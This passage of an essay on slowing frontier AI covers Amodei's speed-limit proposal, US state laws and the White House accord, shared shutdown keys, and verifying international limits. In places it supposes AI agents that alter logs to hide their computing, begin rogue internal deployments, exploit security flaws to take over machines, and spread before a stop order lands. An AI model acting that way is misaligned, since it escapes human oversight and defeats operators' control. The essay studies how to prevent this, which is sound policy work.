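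Cutting the power is also imprecise. To shut down only the agents, officials would have to know which machines the agents were using, and a register of clusters wouldn't include that. The site's own logs might, if the agents hadn't altered them.

### Amodei's plans for slowing down

Amodei has probably published the most detailed plans for slowing AI of anyone who runs a leading AI company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared advanced models to aircraft and proposed mandatory outside tests for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing, with the government able to block models that failed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner.

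By September Amodei also wanted to slow the improvement of models. He argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that safety research needed time to keep up. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones, but he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

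His September plan began with embedded evaluators, who would work inside an AI company with almost the same access as employees and report whether it kept its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need the government's help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Democratic governments would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

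*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned these ideas into principles for a federal law. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a leading model or using it internally, and testers could block internal training as well as releases. That would be much better than rules that apply only at release, because agents could start a rogue deployment inside a company before it released anything.

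The most novel proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. Safety and security staff can use the new model during the wait.

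A wait delays a company by less than the length of the wait, because its researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose the research for the next model would take 180 days with the previous model's help and half as long with the new one's.

| Wait | Days of research | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0 |
| 14 days | 97 | 7 |
| 60 days | 120 | 30 |
| 90 days | 135 | 45 |

The delay here is half the wait, but it would be nine-tenths of the wait if the new model made research ten times faster. So the rule slows a company most when self-improvement is fastest, which is good, but 14 days is very little in either case.

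Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that Anthropic's rule would gain at most 84 days over six generations of models, even assuming that no progress happens during each wait. With the numbers in the table, it would gain 42 days. Häggström thinks a company that might be about to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

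Anthropic's other recent steps may do more to keep its computing under control. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Agents would use flaws of this kind to take over machines. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The pressure he describes is much the same as that on the two data-centre operators in the game.

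A legal speed limit would need a way to decide when a model is significantly more capable than the last one. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, objected that nobody has agreed how to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control. It also noted that a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Without a good measure, a company could avoid a required wait by making ten small improvements instead of one large one. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait, but that would still require measuring the difference in capability.

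### What the law requires

The newest American rules are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is his name for AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord includes commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

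On 3 December the White House set deadlines for carrying out the accord, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies are to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The administration was also considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

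Three states have binding laws on frontier AI. California's has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026; Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

| Rule | Main requirements | Does it address control of computing? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | No, though auditors might notice agents misusing a company's machines |
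| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Only slightly, because companies must consider the risks of using models internally |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | No; it registers developers, not their clusters |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Only if auditors examine what the machines are doing |
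| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (a bill, not law) | A ban on superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development | Indirectly, by limiting what developers may do with their computing |

SB 53 uses computing mainly to define whom it covers, since it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public cluster for researchers, which would spread computing a little more widely. None of the three laws limits how much computing a company may hold or requires anyone to practise a shutdown. Amodei, who supported all three, calls them transparency laws and now wants to go further.

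Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, along with any system that has certain traits the bill treats as precursors, and would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would reach much further than its name suggests. In November Casar made a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. Recursive self-improvement is close to what Amodei calls "full" self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement. He thinks no company should attempt it.

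Federal law could also weaken state AI laws. AGORA's entry for the *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) describes a proposal, not enacted as of July, to override them. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points, though he usually finds Anthropic's proposals too weak. He also lists three bills that Amodei supports, including one on chip security. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would have required location checks on export-controlled chips. Of the American measures discussed here, it would deal most directly with where computing goes.

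### Who would hold the switch

Whoever could switch off the world's computing would have enormous power. In Mohseni's model, people who control a chokepoint keep their leverage over AI the longest. They would also have that leverage over everyone else who needed the chips. A government that renewed every chip's licence could let the licences expire on chips used by a newspaper that criticised it, or favour companies that paid for its campaigns. Sastry and colleagues say such controls could help to entrench authoritarian regimes.

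This danger grows as people depend more on AI. Switching off a city's data centres in 2010 would have been a serious nuisance, but if the city's hospitals and payments ran on AI agents, the threat alone might make its mayor obey. Amodei also worries about what governments could do with AI. He points out that trained people sometimes object to an illegal order, whereas an automated army might not.

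Leaving the switch with companies isn't obviously safer. Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, accepts that Amodei is sincere. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could drop them when they became inconvenient. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Karpf replies that supervisors are inside banks only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

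Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earned a fifth of that for similar work, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if the industry paid them well, they would depend on it. He thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff to be a real check on Anthropic and that the company could revoke its access at any time.

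Others saw the September essay as an attempt to gain an advantage. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. But two of Anthropic's competitors, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, endorsed slowing down, and Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too. Rivals wouldn't normally welcome a plan that helped only Anthropic, though all three might benefit from rules that kept new competitors out.

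In his November plan, Amodei asks Congress to make evaluators and testing compulsory, which answers part of Karpf's criticism. Congress could address the question of who pays the evaluators by charging every large developer a fee and letting a public agency choose the evaluators. Some evaluators would still leave for better-paid jobs, as bank supervisors do. A law based on Amodei's outline also wouldn't meet Karpf's wider objection that the industry shouldn't design its own regulation.

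One way to prevent abuse is to divide control of the switch among several people. Sastry and colleagues describe a "start switch" for very large training runs, which would begin only after several parties, perhaps including a regulator, an independent auditor and an international body, had cryptographically signed the instructions. Some nuclear weapons have similar locks that take more than one person to open.

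The number of signatures required greatly affects how often keyholders block safe runs. Suppose there are five keyholders, and each independently refuses one safe run in ten by mistake. If all five must agree, they will block 41% of safe runs. If any three are enough, they will block less than 1%, and anyone who wanted to start a forbidden run would still have to persuade three of them. Shared keys are less suitable for an emergency stop, because agents may spread while signatures are being collected.

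A stop order could take effect at once and lapse after, say, seven days unless a judge renewed it. Ordinary litigation would be too slow. Anthropic, for example, waited nearly six months for a judge to strike down much of the Pentagon's blacklisting. A short deadline would force the government to present its evidence quickly, though judges often defer to officials who cite national security. Amodei also wants any power to block a model limited to the four dangers he listed, with protection against political favouritism.

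Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing and chips that aren't used for AI, so that the controls wouldn't affect ordinary people's computers. They would also regularly review which chips the rules covered. This seems wise, but it leaves the largest users under government control, and those are the data centres that a society running on agents would need most.

### If one country stays out

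If the United States slowed down and China didn't, China might take the lead. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If each generation lost 30 days, as in the example of a 60-day wait, a six-month lead would last six generations. A country that is ahead can therefore adopt a short speed limit without losing its lead, but it might lose that lead during a long pause.

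Amodei would protect the lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, while seeking cooperation on safety. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Export restrictions and cooperation conflict to some extent, since a country that can't buy chips has more reason to make its own, and American controls wouldn't reach chips made entirely in China. In 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in a chip it sold there. The company publicly denied that its chips contained "kill switches" and argued against adding any.

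Countries that agreed on limits would have to check that the others kept to them. They could declare their clusters and admit inspectors, as nuclear states have done with missiles. If a developer kept suitable logs, an inspector could repeat a few randomly chosen steps of a training run to check that the developer had described it honestly. The developer could host the inspection on its own machines to protect its secrets. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues considered most of these methods immature but thought they could stop countries from racing out of mistaken fear. During the Cold War, for example, exaggerated estimates of Soviet missiles led the United States to build more of its own.

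A government that wanted to cheat would have to hide a cluster. A site large enough to train a leading model within a month would need a great deal of power and cooling, and someone would have to buy perhaps 100,000 chips for it. Building underground would help hide the site, but Sastry and colleagues expect this to add significantly to the cost. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, but Western intelligence agencies found it before it was finished.

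No single method of finding hidden data centres would be reliable. Satellite images can show a large data centre but often can't show whether it contains AI chips, and most don't. If satellite images, electricity records, chip purchases and informants each had a 30% chance per year of exposing a hidden site, and were independent, together they would have a 76% chance. They wouldn't be fully independent, since a government that is good at silencing informants is probably good at hiding purchases too. Inspectors would also have longer than the month of training, because a site of that size usually takes a year or more to build.

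Smaller clusters are much harder to find. If developers learned to split training runs efficiently, a country could divide one among several modest sites, each of which might pass for an ordinary data centre. A satellite could not detect agents using 384 chips inside a registered data centre. The company running the site would have to find them by accounting for what every chip was doing.
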